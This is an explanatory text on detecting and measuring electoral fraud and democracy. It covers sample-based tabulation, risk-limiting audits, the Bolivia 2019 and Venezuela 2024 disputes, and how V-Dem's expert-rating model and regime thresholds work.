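If a candidate's vote share varies across polling stations with a standard deviation of 20 points, a sample of 400 stations has a margin of error of about ±2 points, and a sample of 1,600 has about ±1. These samples contain far more voters than an opinion poll, but people at the same station tend to vote alike, so each extra voter there adds little information.

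In Kenya's 2013 election, Uhuru Kenyatta avoided a runoff by fewer than 10,000 votes out of more than 12 million, or less than 0.1 points. The average gap between the two main candidates at a polling station was 83 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 40. A simple random sample of 1,000 stations would therefore have had a margin of error of about ±2.5 points. Observers can improve the estimate by sampling each region separately, but no realistic sample could have shown whether Kenyatta had avoided a runoff.

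The method also requires access to nearly all the chosen stations until the count is over. In the Moscow experiment, observers failed to get a copy of the official count at 38 of the 156 stations. If a tabulation loses that many stations, and those are where officials have the most to hide, its estimate will be biased in the authorities' favor. Observers also have to assume the local count was honest. If officials stuffed the boxes or invented the station's result, observers will record the false figures.

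### Risk-limiting audits

A risk-limiting audit checks the reported winner against the paper ballots. Auditors draw ballots at random and examine them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count all the ballots. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will approve a wrong outcome. With a limit of 5%, the audit will lead to a full count in at least 95% of cases where the reported winner actually lost.

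The most efficient version requires a record of how the machine read each ballot. Suppose the reported winner leads by 5% of all ballots. One misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, so if the outcome is wrong, the machines must have misread at least 2.5% of the ballots. The chance that n randomly drawn ballots include none of these is at most 0.975ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 119. Auditors who check 119 ballots and find no errors can therefore stop. With a lead of 1%, they would need to check 598. The required sample is almost the same size for a city as for a large country.

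Without such records, auditors have to treat the ballots more like an opinion poll. In a two-candidate race with a reported result of 52.5% to 47.5%, they can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.05 for each ballot for the reported winner and by 0.95 for each ballot for the loser, and stop when the score reaches 20. If the reported winner didn't win, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported result is accurate, the audit takes about 2,400 ballots on average.

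Both versions require a random sample. *In Search of the Black Swan* (Hausmann and Rigobon, 2011) argues that the audit three days after Venezuela's 2004 recall referendum used a sample that was neither random nor representative.

Custody of the ballots is just as important. In Vlasikha, auditors would have found that the ballots matched the announced results very well, because the fraudsters had apparently replaced them. An audit can show that officials correctly counted the ballots in the box, but other safeguards must show that voters put them there. Online votes, like most of Moscow's in the 2026 Duma election, leave no paper ballots to sample.

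### Late votes in Bolivia in 2019

In Bolivia's presidential election of 20 October 2019, President Evo Morales needed a ten-point lead to avoid a runoff. At 7:50 p.m., with about 83% of polling stations counted, the electoral authority reported a lead of 7.87 points. It then published no updates for nearly 24 hours, after which the lead was 10.15 points, and his final lead was 10.57.

The Organization of American States (OAS), which observed the election, called the change "drastic and hard-to-explain" and then audited the vote. When the preliminary audit report came out on 10 November, Morales agreed to new elections, but within hours the heads of the military and police asked him to resign, and he fled to Mexico. The final audit report, published after he had left, described a "massive and unexplainable surge" for him in the last 5% of the count.

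Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, found that Morales had been gaining all evening. His average lead was near zero at the first stations to report and about 40 points at the last. They think education explains much of this. Bolivia selects poll workers by lot from each station's own voters, and less educated poll workers probably take a little longer to finish the paperwork. Less educated voters were also more likely to support Morales. Even a short delay mattered, because at the busiest time a station reporting ten minutes later fell behind about a tenth of the country. The trend became much flatter when the researchers accounted for education, region and how rural an area was.

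The OAS's method could make a steady trend look like a sudden surge. To draw its graph, the OAS averaged the results near each point, separately on either side of the 95% mark. If a candidate's share rises smoothly from 50% to 60% during the last tenth of the count, it averages 52.5% in the first half of that period and 57.5% in the second, so a graph of averages can show a jump in the middle where there is none. When Idrobo and colleagues fitted sloping lines instead, the jump disappeared. They also found that the OAS had left out the 4.4% of tally sheets that never entered the preliminary count, although it said it had included them. A second OAS graph had sorted the times alphabetically, so that 7:01 p.m. came straight after 7:01 a.m.

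Their own estimate of the jump is 2.7 points, with a 95% range from −4.4 to 7.3. Even if all of it had come from the runner-up, it would have added less than 0.3 points to Morales's national lead, which cleared the threshold by 0.57. A jump at the top of the range would have added about 0.7. The data therefore provide no good evidence of a surge, but they can't quite rule out one large enough to have put him over the threshold.

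Some analysts still defend the claim. Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* compares Morales's support before and after the 95% mark within six of the country's nine departments and finds a sharp difference. Comparing within departments controls for differences between them, but a trend within each department could still produce a gap.

Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover compared stations at the same voting centre. Morales did better at stations that reported after the authority stopped publishing results, which they took as evidence of fraud. Idrobo and colleagues reply that the trend also existed within voting centres before publication stopped. Stations at the same centre can have different kinds of voters because Bolivia assigns voters to stations alphabetically by surname, and surnames are related to ethnicity, which is related to education and political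 support.

Rosnick (2022) concluded that Escobari and Hoover's methods detect fraud where none exists. A simulation published by CEPR, a Washington think tank, shows that comparisons of this kind can also miss real fraud. If somebody adds false votes evenly across all the stations of a late-reporting centre, the stations will not differ from one another. *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2024) rejects a newer statistical case for fraud, partly because the groups compared in that case were already converging before the supposed manipulation.

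Mebane (2019) used the eforensics model and estimated that some votes were fraudulent, but too few to decide the result. This is mildly reassuring, since eforensics is more prone than most models to misclassify honest votes as fraudulent.

The statistical case against Morales was weak, but it had enormous consequences. Its failure doesn't prove that the election was clean, as Idrobo and colleagues acknowledge, and the OAS audit had raised other concerns. A more direct way to look for tampering with the totals was to compare the final results with photographs of the tally sheets. An operator at each voting centre had photographed every sheet and sent the picture to the electoral authority, mostly before 9 p.m. The comparison could reveal later changes without anyone having to decide what a normal trend looks like.

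### Tally sheets in Venezuela in 2024

Venezuela's electoral council announced on 29 July 2024 that President Nicolás Maduro had won re-election with 51.2% of the vote, against 44.2% for Edmundo González. It gave updated national totals on 2 August but published no results for individual polling stations, claiming that a cyberattack had disrupted its systems. The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) notes that the council cancelled three audits, one of which could have provided information about the alleged attack. The panel knew of no precedent in contemporary democratic elections for announcing an outcome without publishing the details.

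Most forensic methods need results from individual polling stations, but the totals in the first announcement are odd in themselves. The council gave Maduro 5,150,092 votes and González 4,445,978. These are exactly 51.2% and 44.2% of 10,058,774, rounded to whole votes. In a real count of that size, a candidate's total would fall this close to an exact tenth of a percentage point in about one election in 10,000. It looks as though somebody started with the percentages and calculated the votes from them. An official might have done this innocently, to turn rounded percentages back into vote totals for a speech. The 2 August figures don't show the same pattern.

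The tally sheets were much better evidence. After the polls closed, each voting machine printed its results with a QR code and a unique hash code. Officials and party agents signed the printout, and the agents were entitled to a copy. Opposition leader María Corina Machado announced within 24 hours that her coalition had more than two-thirds of the sheets, according to ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets*. The opposition then put them online for anyone to inspect. There were 30,026 voting machines in total, according to *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024) by MOE, a Colombian observer group. The opposition's sheets covered 81.7% of stations, which would be about 24,500 sheets.

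The opposition counted about 67% of the vote on these sheets for González and about 30% for Maduro. Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis (2024) analysed the sheets for the Associated Press in *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results* and also found that González had won significantly more votes than the government acknowledged.

The sheets were not a random sample, and the opposition may have found it easier to collect them where it was popular. But if the missing stations were of similar size, González's 67% of the vote at 81.7% of the stations amounts to almost 55% of the national vote. He would then have had a majority even if nobody at the missing stations had voted for him.

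The other possibility is forgery. The UN panel examined a small sample of the published sheets and found all the original security features, which it thought would be very difficult to fabricate, though it did not check the vote totals. The authorities had their own originals and could have exposed a forged sheet by publishing the real one. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) says they had still not published any station results when it came out, and concludes that the sheets show a "clear and convincing victory" for González. CBS News' *Independent experts legitimize tally sheets proving Maduro lost presidential election* reports that a Carter Center expert told the OAS that the ruling party itself knew the true result.

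*Forensic Analysis of the Venezuelan Recall Referendum* (2011) describes how several groups of statisticians analysed the results of the 2004 referendum and reached opposite conclusions about fraud. In 2024, people could check the results by adding up the tally sheets, without a theory of how Venezuelans would vote in an honest election.

This was possible because the machines recorded the votes accurately, as far as anyone can tell, and because enough party agents left with their copies. At all seven stations where Carter Center observers watched the close of voting, agents received the printouts, and citizens checked the machine's result by counting paper receipts by hand. Elsewhere, the UN panel heard several reports that officials had kept opposition agents from getting a copy. If officials had done this across the country, the opposition would have had little evidence against the official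 result except two suspiciously neat percentages.

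## How V-Dem turns expert judgements into scores

To compare countries on things that vote counts don't show, such as media control, researchers have to ask people who know each country well. V-Dem does this on a very large scale, and one of its questions is whether a national election was free and fair.

*Codebook* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) gives the question and its five possible answers. Experts should consider everything from the period before the election to its aftermath, except the legal extent of the right to vote, which V-Dem measures separately.

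| Answer | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No, not at all | The official result had little or nothing to do with what the people wanted |
| 1 | Not really | There was some competition, but irregularities changed who won |
| 2 | Ambiguous | There was real competition but also significant irregularities, and it is hard to tell whether they changed who won |
| 3 | Yes, somewhat | There was some fraud or other irregularity, but it did not change who won |
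| 4 | Yes | Mistakes and logistical problems were mostly unintentional and had no significant consequences |

An expert therefore has to judge both how much manipulation there was and whether it decided the election. If officials add five points to a president's margin, answer 3 fits if the president was already winning by 20, but answer 1 fits if the president was losing by two. The judgement can be very hard, as it was after Turkey's 2017 referendum.

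### Who the experts are

V-Dem tries to find at least five experts to answer each question about each country, according to *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), the guide to version 16 of the data. It usually invites seven or more because some drop out, but it can't always reach five for small countries that few people study. The questions are grouped into surveys by theme, such as elections or the media, and V-Dem recruited an average of 5.1 experts per survey in each country. V-Dem released version 16 in March 2026, with scores up to the end of 2025.

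At least three of the five experts should be citizens or permanent residents of the country, which is meant to prevent a Western bias. V-Dem makes exceptions where taking part would put local experts at risk, or where it can't find enough who are qualified and independent of the government. It rejects candidates with close ties to political parties or senior officials. About three-quarters of its experts have PhDs, and roughly 70% work at universities. They receive a small payment, work without consulting each other, and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100.

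V-Dem keeps the experts' identities secret and will neither confirm nor deny that a particular person took part. Some governments might otherwise punish experts for a low rating, and others might pressure them because international organisations use the scores to assess countries. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a country's five experts all work in the same department or get their information from the same newspaper. Outsiders can still check the ratings, because V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) offers the individual answers to 273 questions, with an estimate of each expert's reliability.

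### Why two experts rate the same election differently

V-Dem combines the answers with a measurement model, a statistical procedure that turns several experts' ratings into one estimate with a margin of uncertainty. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how it works. The model assumes that every election has a true level of freedom and fairness, z, on a continuous scale. Nobody can observe z directly. Each expert perceives it with some error:

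perceived value = z + error

Experts with a small typical error, σ, are reliable, and those with a large σ are not. Each expert then converts the perceived value into one of the five answers using personal thresholds. The probability that an expert gives a particular answer is

P(answer) = F((upper − z) / σ) − F((lower − z) / σ)

Here "lower" and "upper" are the expert's thresholds on either side of that answer, and F is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a given value.

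Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, rate the same election. Ben is stricter, so his thresholds are half a point higher.

| Answer | Ana's range | Ben's range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below −1.5 | Below −1.0 |
| 1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −1.0 to 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| 4 | Above 1.5 | Above 2.0 |

If the true value is 0.7 and both perceive it correctly, Ana answers 3 and Ben answers 2. They differ only in what they count as "somewhat" free and fair. A simple average would give 2.5, but replacing Ben with someone who shares Ana's standards would raise it to 3, even though the election is the same.

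The model avoids this by accounting for each expert's thresholds. Ana's answer places the election between 0.5 and 1.5, and Ben's places it between 0 and 1.0, so the true value must be between 0.5 and 1.0. Two experts with Ana's thresholds would both have answered 3, which would have narrowed the value only to between 0.5 and 1.5.

The model estimates experts' thresholds from their ratings, because V-Dem doesn't ask experts for them. Most of the original experts rated their country for every year since 1900. If Ben's ratings are usually the same as Ana's or one step lower, he is most likely stricter.

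Experts also make mistakes. If Ana's typical error is 0.5, she will answer 3 about 60% of the time and 2 about 34% of the time. If her typical error is 2, she will answer 3 only about 20% of the time, and 4 will be her most likely answer. The model estimates each expert's reliability and gives more weight to the reliable ones. Because nobody knows the true values, this estimate depends mainly on how well an expert's ratings fit those of the others, after allowing for different thresholds.

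### Comparing experts from different countries

Comparing standards between countries is harder because most experts rate only one country. Suppose five experts on country A all answer 2, and five experts on country B all answer 3. Country A may have had a worse election, or its experts may be stricter. Nobody can tell which from these ratings. Experts do differ in strictness. When V-Dem tested whether experts' personal characteristics predicted their ratings, the only consistent pattern was that experts rated their own country more harshly than foreigners did.

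To address this, V-Dem uses bridge coders, experts who also rate a second country over a long period. If one of country A's experts rates country B's election as 2, and B's own experts rate it as 3, A's expert is probably stricter. The model adjusts that expert's thresholds. It also adjusts those of A's other experts, but by less, because it assumes that experts on the same country have similar standards. It also assumes that each country's standards are fairly close to a world average. Pemstein and colleagues decided how close after a lot of experimentation and discussion, but they call their choice "somewhat arbitrary".

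V-Dem has 600 to 700 bridge coders, but its own tests suggest that this is too few to make countries fully comparable. Few people know two countries well enough to rate both. So since 2016 V-Dem has also used anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary cases without names or dates. A vignette about elections might describe a country where the opposition campaigned freely and officials in two provinces stuffed some ballot boxes, though not enough to change the winner. All experts read the same facts, so if they rate the case differently, they are probably applying different standards. Vignettes are optional, but in recent updates nearly 80% of returning experts have rated some. V-Dem rewrites vignettes that experts rank inconsistently, and in 2018 it replaced about a fifth of them.

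The model also starts with a value for each country, called a prior, and updates it using the ratings. The usual choice is zero, roughly the world average. This causes problems for countries with few links to the rest of the data, because the model pulls their scores towards the middle. Pemstein and colleagues illustrate this with ratings of political killings in the Netherlands. The experts were unanimous only for 2013 and 2014, when they all agreed that there were none, yet with a starting value of zero the Dutch score fell in those years.

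V-Dem instead uses the average of the experts' raw ratings as its prior, weighted by their stated confidence and put on a common scale. With this prior, the Dutch score peaked in 2013 and 2014. The prior corrects the artificial pull towards the middle, but it starts from the assumption that experts everywhere have the same standards. Bridge coders and vignettes can correct that assumption, but where there are few of them, a country with unusually strict experts will probably keep a score that is too low. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such problems.

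### The published score and its interval

Like eforensics, V-Dem's model uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw many plausible solutions. It draws 1,800 for each question, and the published score is their median. Scores typically run from −5 to 5, with zero close to the average for all countries and years.

V-Dem also converts the score back to the experts' original 0–4 scale, which is easier to interpret. Suppose a typical expert has Ana's thresholds and an error of 1. For an election with a true value of 0.7, this expert would answer 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of about 1%, 10%, 31%, 37% and 21%. The average answer is about 2.7, so V-Dem would publish roughly that figure.

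V-Dem publishes each score with an interval that contains 68% of the model's probability, or about one standard deviation on either side. Even if the model's assumptions are correct, about one true value in three will be outside its interval. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

The interval is wider when there are few experts, when they disagree, or when their estimated reliability is low. To avoid overstating certainty, V-Dem treats a long period in which no expert changes a rating as one observation. Otherwise, an expert who gave a northern European country top marks every year since 1945 would count as having made about 80 separate judgements, when they may have made only one.

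### From one question to an index of democracy

V-Dem's Clean Elections Index combines the "free and fair" question with seven others. The table, based on figures from V-Dem (2026), shows how much of the variation in each question is unrelated to the rest.

| Question | Unshared variation |
|---|---|
| Was the election free and fair? | 0.304 |
| Were there other deliberate irregularities, such as ballot stuffing or misreported votes? | 0.325 |
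| Did the government intimidate the opposition? | 0.348 |
| Was the voter register reasonably accurate? | 0.433 |
| Was the election authority independent? | 0.484 |
| Did the election authority have enough staff and money? | 0.529 |
| Was there vote buying? | 0.554 |
| Was there election violence by people outside the government? | 0.640 |

V-Dem uses factor analysis to estimate the single underlying quantity that best explains why the answers to the eight questions tend to rise and fall together. The "free and fair" question has the least variation that it doesn't share with the others, so the index follows it most closely. V-Dem then converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1.

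Clean elections (C) is one of five components of V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which is based on political scientist Robert Dahl's account of the institutions a democracy needs. The others are elected officials (E), freedom of association (A), freedom of expression and alternative sources of information (X), and suffrage (S), the share of adult citizens with the legal right to vote. All five run from 0 to 1, and the formula is

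index = ½ × (E/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + X/4) + ½ × (E × S × C × A × X)

The first half is a weighted average, in which a strong component can make up for a weak one. The second half is a product, in which one very low component brings down the total however high the others are. Coppedge and colleagues see good arguments for both. The product is useful because universal suffrage matters little if the elections are fraudulent. The average is useful because, where some people can't vote, it still matters whether they can protest and read independent news, as they could in Switzerland before 1971 and couldn't in Mussolini's Italy. V-Dem had no strong reason to prefer either, so it gave them equal weight. Elected officials and suffrage count for less in the average because a country can score well on them just by having the right formal institutions.

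Suppose a country scores 1 for suffrage and elected officials, 0.8 for association and expression, and 0.3 for clean elections:

- The weighted average is 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.075 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.725.
- The product is 1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.192.
- The index is half of 0.725 plus half of 0.192, or about 0.46.

If the clean elections score were also 0.8, the index would be 0.68. If that score were 0, the product would be 0, but the index would still be about 0.33 because of the average.

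Coppedge and colleagues report that the index correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with versions that use other formulas, so the choice of formula has little effect on how countries compare with each other. But it can have a large effect on their scores, which matters when V-Dem uses fixed cut-offs to sort countries into regime categories. The country in the example would get 0.73 from the average alone and 0.19 from the product alone.

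V-Dem calculates an interval for the index by applying the formula to 900 draws from the results for each component. The interval therefore includes uncertainty about the experts' ratings, but not about whether the formula is the right one.

### Errors that all the experts share

The model corrects for differences in how strict and how careful experts are, but it assumes that they "get things right on average", as Pemstein and colleagues put it. They acknowledge that it largely ignores systematic bias beyond differences in experts' thresholds.

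Suppose officials secretly changed enough votes to decide an election, and none of the country's five experts knows. The true value is −0.8, which a typical expert with full knowledge would rate as 1, meaning that irregularities changed who won. But the experts have all read the same reassuring reports, which raises their perceptions by 1.5 points:

perceived value = −0.8 + 1.5 + individual error = 0.7 + individual error

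These experts will give each answer with the same probability as experts who correctly perceive an election with a true value of 0.7. The ratings depend only on the sum of the true value and the shared error, so no statistical method can separate the two using the ratings alone.

The interval doesn't reveal the problem either. Suppose each expert's error has a part that all five share and an individual part, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If we ignore the prior, averaging five ratings reduces the individual part to about 0.22 but leaves the shared part at 0.5, so the true margin of error is about 0.55. The model can estimate only the individual part, because only that part makes the experts disagree, so its margin would be about 0.22. With 20 experts, the model's margin would fall to 0.11, making the score look much more certain, but the true margin would still be 0.51.

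If one of five experts knows about the fraud and correctly perceives −0.8 while the other four perceive 0.7, the simple average is 0.4. If the model gives that expert only a quarter of the normal weight, the estimate rises to about 0.6, further from the truth. One unusual rating wouldn't reduce an expert's weight that much, because the model estimates reliability from all of the expert's ratings on a question. The disagreement would also widen the uncertainty interval. The risk is greater when an expert has been right about hidden fraud for years while the others were wrong, because the model would probably treat that expert as unreliable, unusually strict, or both.

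V-Dem's other safeguards do little to solve this problem:

- **Vignettes** give experts all the facts. They show how experts judge what they know, but not whether they know what happened in a real election.
- **Bridge coders** can help if they have different information. But people who mainly study another country may be even more dependent on published reports.
- **The prior** is an average of the same ratings, so it contains the same error.
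- **The other seven questions** don't cancel the error, because experts who are unaware of fraud will probably also overrate the independence of the election authority and underestimate other irregularities.
- **Quality checks** compare experts' new ratings with their own earlier ones and with those of their colleagues. This can identify an expert who stands out, but not a group that is wrong together. V-Dem rarely acts on these checks anyway, and has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen of its 5,000 experts.

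Coppedge and colleagues also compare the Electoral Democracy Index with older measures of democracy. It correlates at 0.90 with the political rights ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation, and at 0.85 with the Polity index. These correlations are good evidence that V-Dem's scores aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the scores are free of errors they share with the other measures, because people who rate countries for different organisations may rely on the same news and observer reports. Coppedge and colleagues consider such comparisons of limited use, partly because they doubt the quality of the older measures.

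V-Dem can correct some shared errors. Bridge coders and vignettes can reveal when all the experts on one country are too strict, but not when experts everywhere become stricter at the same time. Researchers dispute whether something like this worldwide shift has happened in recent years. Shared errors can also make a country's score too low. In 2019, experts on Bolivia who trusted the OAS's claim of an unexplainable surge in late votes would have had a reason to rate the election too harshly.

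The best argument for V-Dem is that elections are hard to manipulate in secret. Coppedge and colleagues point out that a government can hide economic data but can't easily hide the features of an election that favour it, because so many citizens, journalists and foreign organisations are watching. This is convincing for many kinds of manipulation. Banning a candidate is usually public, and stuffing ballot boxes at thousands of polling stations requires thousands of people, some of whom will talk or make mistakes on camera. Five specialists are unlikely to all miss fraud on that scale, although they might misjudge whether it changed the winner.

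The argument is much weaker when only a few people need to know about the manipulation. If someone altered Moscow's electronic vote totals, experts would have little evidence and would have to rely on what they already thought of the authorities. Their ratings could easily agree for that reason alone. In the earlier example, if the experts rated clean elections at 0.8 when the correct figure was 0.3, the Electoral Democracy Index would be 0.68 instead of 0.46, even if they got everything else right.

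If the facts come out later, V-Dem can partly correct the error, because new experts rate every year from 2005 onwards and can use information that wasn't available at the time of the election. Until then, the country keeps a score that is too high, possibly with a narrow interval.

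## How V-Dem's scores sort hybrid regimes

Many people who use V-Dem's data want to know whether a country is a democracy, which they can't tell from a score of 0.46. V-Dem's annual reports therefore also sort countries into four types, using a rule from Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg's *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (2018). The rule produces some of V-Dem's most quoted figures, such as the share of the world's people who live in autocracies (74%). But as Nord and colleagues point out, V-Dem's Steering Committee officially endorses only the main indices, not this classification.

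### The thresholds

The thresholds in the table come from V-Dem's version 15 codebook, published in March 2025. V-Dem scores individual questions from 0 to 4 and indices from 0 to 1.

| Type | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | Fails the conditions for an electoral autocracy |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the chief executive and the legislature (above 1), but fails at least one condition for an electoral democracy |
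| Electoral democracy | Multiparty elections (above 2), free and fair elections (above 2), and Electoral Democracy Index above 0.5 |
| Liberal democracy | All the conditions for an electoral democracy, plus transparent and predictable law enforcement (above 3), access to justice for men and for women (each above 3), and Liberal Component Index above 0.8 |

The chief executive is the head of state or the head of government, whichever has more power to appoint and dismiss ministers. A country where parties compete for seats in parliament can therefore still be a closed autocracy if an unelected king controls the cabinet.

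Lührmann and colleagues admit that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary. They chose it because a country above the midpoint is more democratic than not. They added the two conditions on elections because a country's strengths elsewhere can make up for seriously flawed elections. Under the index's formula, a country with full marks on the other four components passes 0.5 as soon as its clean elections score exceeds 0.2. The "free and fair" condition is meant to stop such a country from counting as a democracy. It requires an answer above 2, because a 2 means that it is hard to tell whether irregularities changed who won.

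The Liberal Component Index averages scores for individual liberties and equality before the law, the courts' power to constrain the executive, and the legislature's power to do so. In an early version of the rule, it was the only extra condition for a liberal democracy. Under that version, Hungary and Tunisia counted as liberal democracies in 2016, and so did the United States before the civil rights improvements of 1968. Lührmann and colleagues thought these results were wrong and added the conditions on law enforcement and access to justice. That was probably an improvement, but it means the rule partly reflects what its designers already believed about particular countries.

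### North Macedonia and the grey zone

Lührmann and colleagues use Macedonia (now North Macedonia) in 2016 as an example of a borderline case. It scored 3.9 for multiparty elections and 3.0 for free and fair elections, both well above 2. Its Electoral Democracy Index was 0.53, just above 0.5, so it counted as an electoral democracy. But the index's 68% interval extended down to 0.48, which is in the autocratic range.

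If the uncertainty is roughly normal, 0.48 is one standard deviation below 0.53, and there is about a 27% chance that the true value was below 0.5. Lührmann and colleagues therefore labelled the country "Electoral Democracy Lower Bound", and it was still in that category at the end of 2025.

The rule has similar labels for the areas on both sides of every boundary, which V-Dem's reports call grey zones. An electoral democracy is in the grey zone next to autocracy if the interval for any of its three conditions crosses the threshold, because failing one condition would make it an autocracy. An electoral autocracy is in the grey zone next to democracy only if the upper ends of all three intervals are on the democratic side.

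In their 2026 report, Nord and colleagues warn that typologies "risk misclassifying countries when data puts them very close to thresholds". They count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but 13 of the democracies might be autocracies and eight of the autocracies might be democracies, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Reclassifying Indonesia and Mexico, two of the eight doubtful autocracies, as democracies would lower the share of the world's people living in autocracies by about five percentage points.

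The grey zones don't include every doubtful case. A country whose lower estimate is just above 0.5 falls outside them, even though it still has nearly a 16% chance of being below the threshold. The intervals also don't account for errors that all the experts share. In the previous section's example of undetected fraud, the experts' mistake raised the Electoral Democracy Index from 0.46 to 0.68, enough to reclassify an electoral autocracy as an electoral democracy. If the experts all agreed, the interval might be narrow enough to keep the country out of the grey zone.

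### Electoral and competitive authoritarianism

Lührmann and colleagues based the category of electoral autocracy on two older concepts, one of which is Schedler's electoral authoritarianism. Schedler sees the minimal norms of democratic elections as links in a chain. If a government seriously breaks one of them, the election is undemocratic, however well it respects the others.

The other concept, competitive authoritarianism, comes from the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way and is narrower. It covers regimes where opposition parties can campaign seriously and sometimes win, but the government abuses its control of the state to give itself a large advantage. A country whose elections are only for show would not qualify, although it could still be electoral authoritarian in Schedler's sense.

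The Regimes of the World rule only partly follows Schedler's logic. A country with a low enough score for multiparty or free and fair elections can't be classified as a democracy, whatever its other scores. But a country with heavy media censorship can be, as long as its other scores keep its total on the index above 0.5.

The rule also doesn't separate electoral autocracies where the opposition has a realistic chance of winning from those where it doesn't. At the end of 2025, the category included Russia as well as Ukraine, where a sitting president lost the 2019 election by a wide margin.

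### Countries that changed category in 2025

In the 2026 report, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Zambia moved down to electoral autocracy, while Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria moved up to electoral democracy, according to the advocacy group Democracy Without Borders. All six are in the grey zone. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 would change a country's label, so these moves are weak evidence that anything important happened there in 2025.

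V-Dem's more cautious test for real change is whether small yearly movements in the Electoral Democracy Index add up to more than 0.1 over several years. By this test, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18 were becoming more democratic. V-Dem also recalculates its scores for all years with every release, so a country's category in an old report may differ from its category for the same year in the current data.

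The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years and is now classed as an electoral democracy. Its Electoral Democracy Index fell from 0.84 to 0.74, according to a statement from V-Dem's Steering Committee. Even the lower estimate, 0.69, is far above the 0.5 threshold for electoral democracy, so the country was downgraded because it no longer met the liberal criteria. The largest declines were mainly in limits on the president's power, the rule of law, individual liberties and freedom of expression.

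The United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which combines the electoral and liberal scores, fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 show a larger one-year drop. The decline is much clearer than the change of category, because the United States is in the grey zone next to liberal democracy.

### Election scores between elections

The American decline happened without any change in the election indicators. V-Dem's experts rate these indicators only in national election years, so the election scores for 2025 describe the elections of November 2024. The Steering Committee notes that this limits how far a country's Electoral Democracy Index can fall in a year without an election.

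This is reasonable for describing past elections, since there is nothing new to rate until people vote again, but it is a problem for anyone who wants an early warning. Suppose a country that votes every five years holds an election in May 2025, and a month later someone secretly gains control of its counting software. The fraud rating will stay the same until the 2030 election, and V-Dem will probably publish the 2030 scores in March 2031, almost six years after the takeover. Experts rate other things every year, such as media censorship, but a secret change to the software needn't affect those things.

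The delay can also make a country look more democratic than it is. Suppose a country scores 1 for elected officials and suffrage and 0.9 for the other three components, giving it an index of 0.83. If the software would reduce the clean elections score to 0.2, the index should fall to 0.46 once experts have rated the next election, provided they find out about the fraud. Until then, the index will stay at 0.83.

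The wait is shorter for the United States, because the November 2026 midterms belong in V-Dem's data for 2026, which should come out around March 2027 if V-Dem keeps to its usual schedule. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director and one of the rule's designers, called the midterms "a critical test" in a V-Dem announcement and said the country would fall further if the election indicators declined too.

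### Three labels for India

Other organisations divide the middle of the range differently. Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties and labels countries Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) scores countries from 0 to 10 and classes them as full democracies (above 8), flawed democracies (above 6), hybrid regimes (above 4) or authoritarian regimes (4 or below).

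Freedom House's middle label, Partly Free, doesn't specify whether a country is a democracy. Lührmann and colleagues compared their Regimes of the World classification with Freedom House's for 1973 to 2016. When they counted only Free countries as democracies, the two agreed in 88.8% of cases. Including Partly Free countries lowered agreement to 75.5%, because Regimes of the World classifies most of them as autocracies.

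India shows how far the indices' labels can diverge. V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy and, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi, gave it 0.38 on the Electoral Democracy Index for 2025. Freedom House's 2026 report rates it Partly Free, with a score of 62 out of 100, according to The Wire. The EIU called it a flawed democracy in its index for 2024.

The first two labels are compatible, but V-Dem and the EIU disagree about whether India is a democracy. This may be partly because they combine scores differently. The EIU takes a simple average of five categories, including political participation and political culture, which have no direct counterpart in V-Dem's electoral index. Half of V-Dem's index is the product of its component scores, so mediocre scores lower it sharply.

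A hypothetical country that scores 1 for both suffrage and elected officials and 0.51 for each of the other three components would get 0.38 from V-Dem's formula. India has the same overall score, though its component scores are different. The weighted average alone would give the hypothetical country 0.63, which is above V-Dem's threshold for democracy. The equivalent on the EIU's scale, 6.3, would make it a flawed democracy. Experts at the two organisations may also disagree about the facts, but even people who agreed on every fact about this country could disagree about whether it is a democracy if they used different formulas.

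### The Indian government's objections

The classification of India has a large effect on V-Dem's global figures. India has nearly 1.5 billion people, so if V-Dem counted it as a democracy, the share of the world's people living in autocracies would fall from 74% to about 56%.

V-Dem first announced that India had become an electoral autocracy in its 2021 report, according to Newslaundry's *India becomes ‘an electoral autocracy’. Indian press mostly ignores it* (2021). V-Dem has since revised its scores, and DT Next's *V-Dem report*, an editorial on the 2026 data, dates the change to 2017. The 2021 report described a gradual decline in areas such as media freedom, so the label doesn't mean that officials falsified the count. The opposition leader Rahul Gandhi has made that accusation separately.

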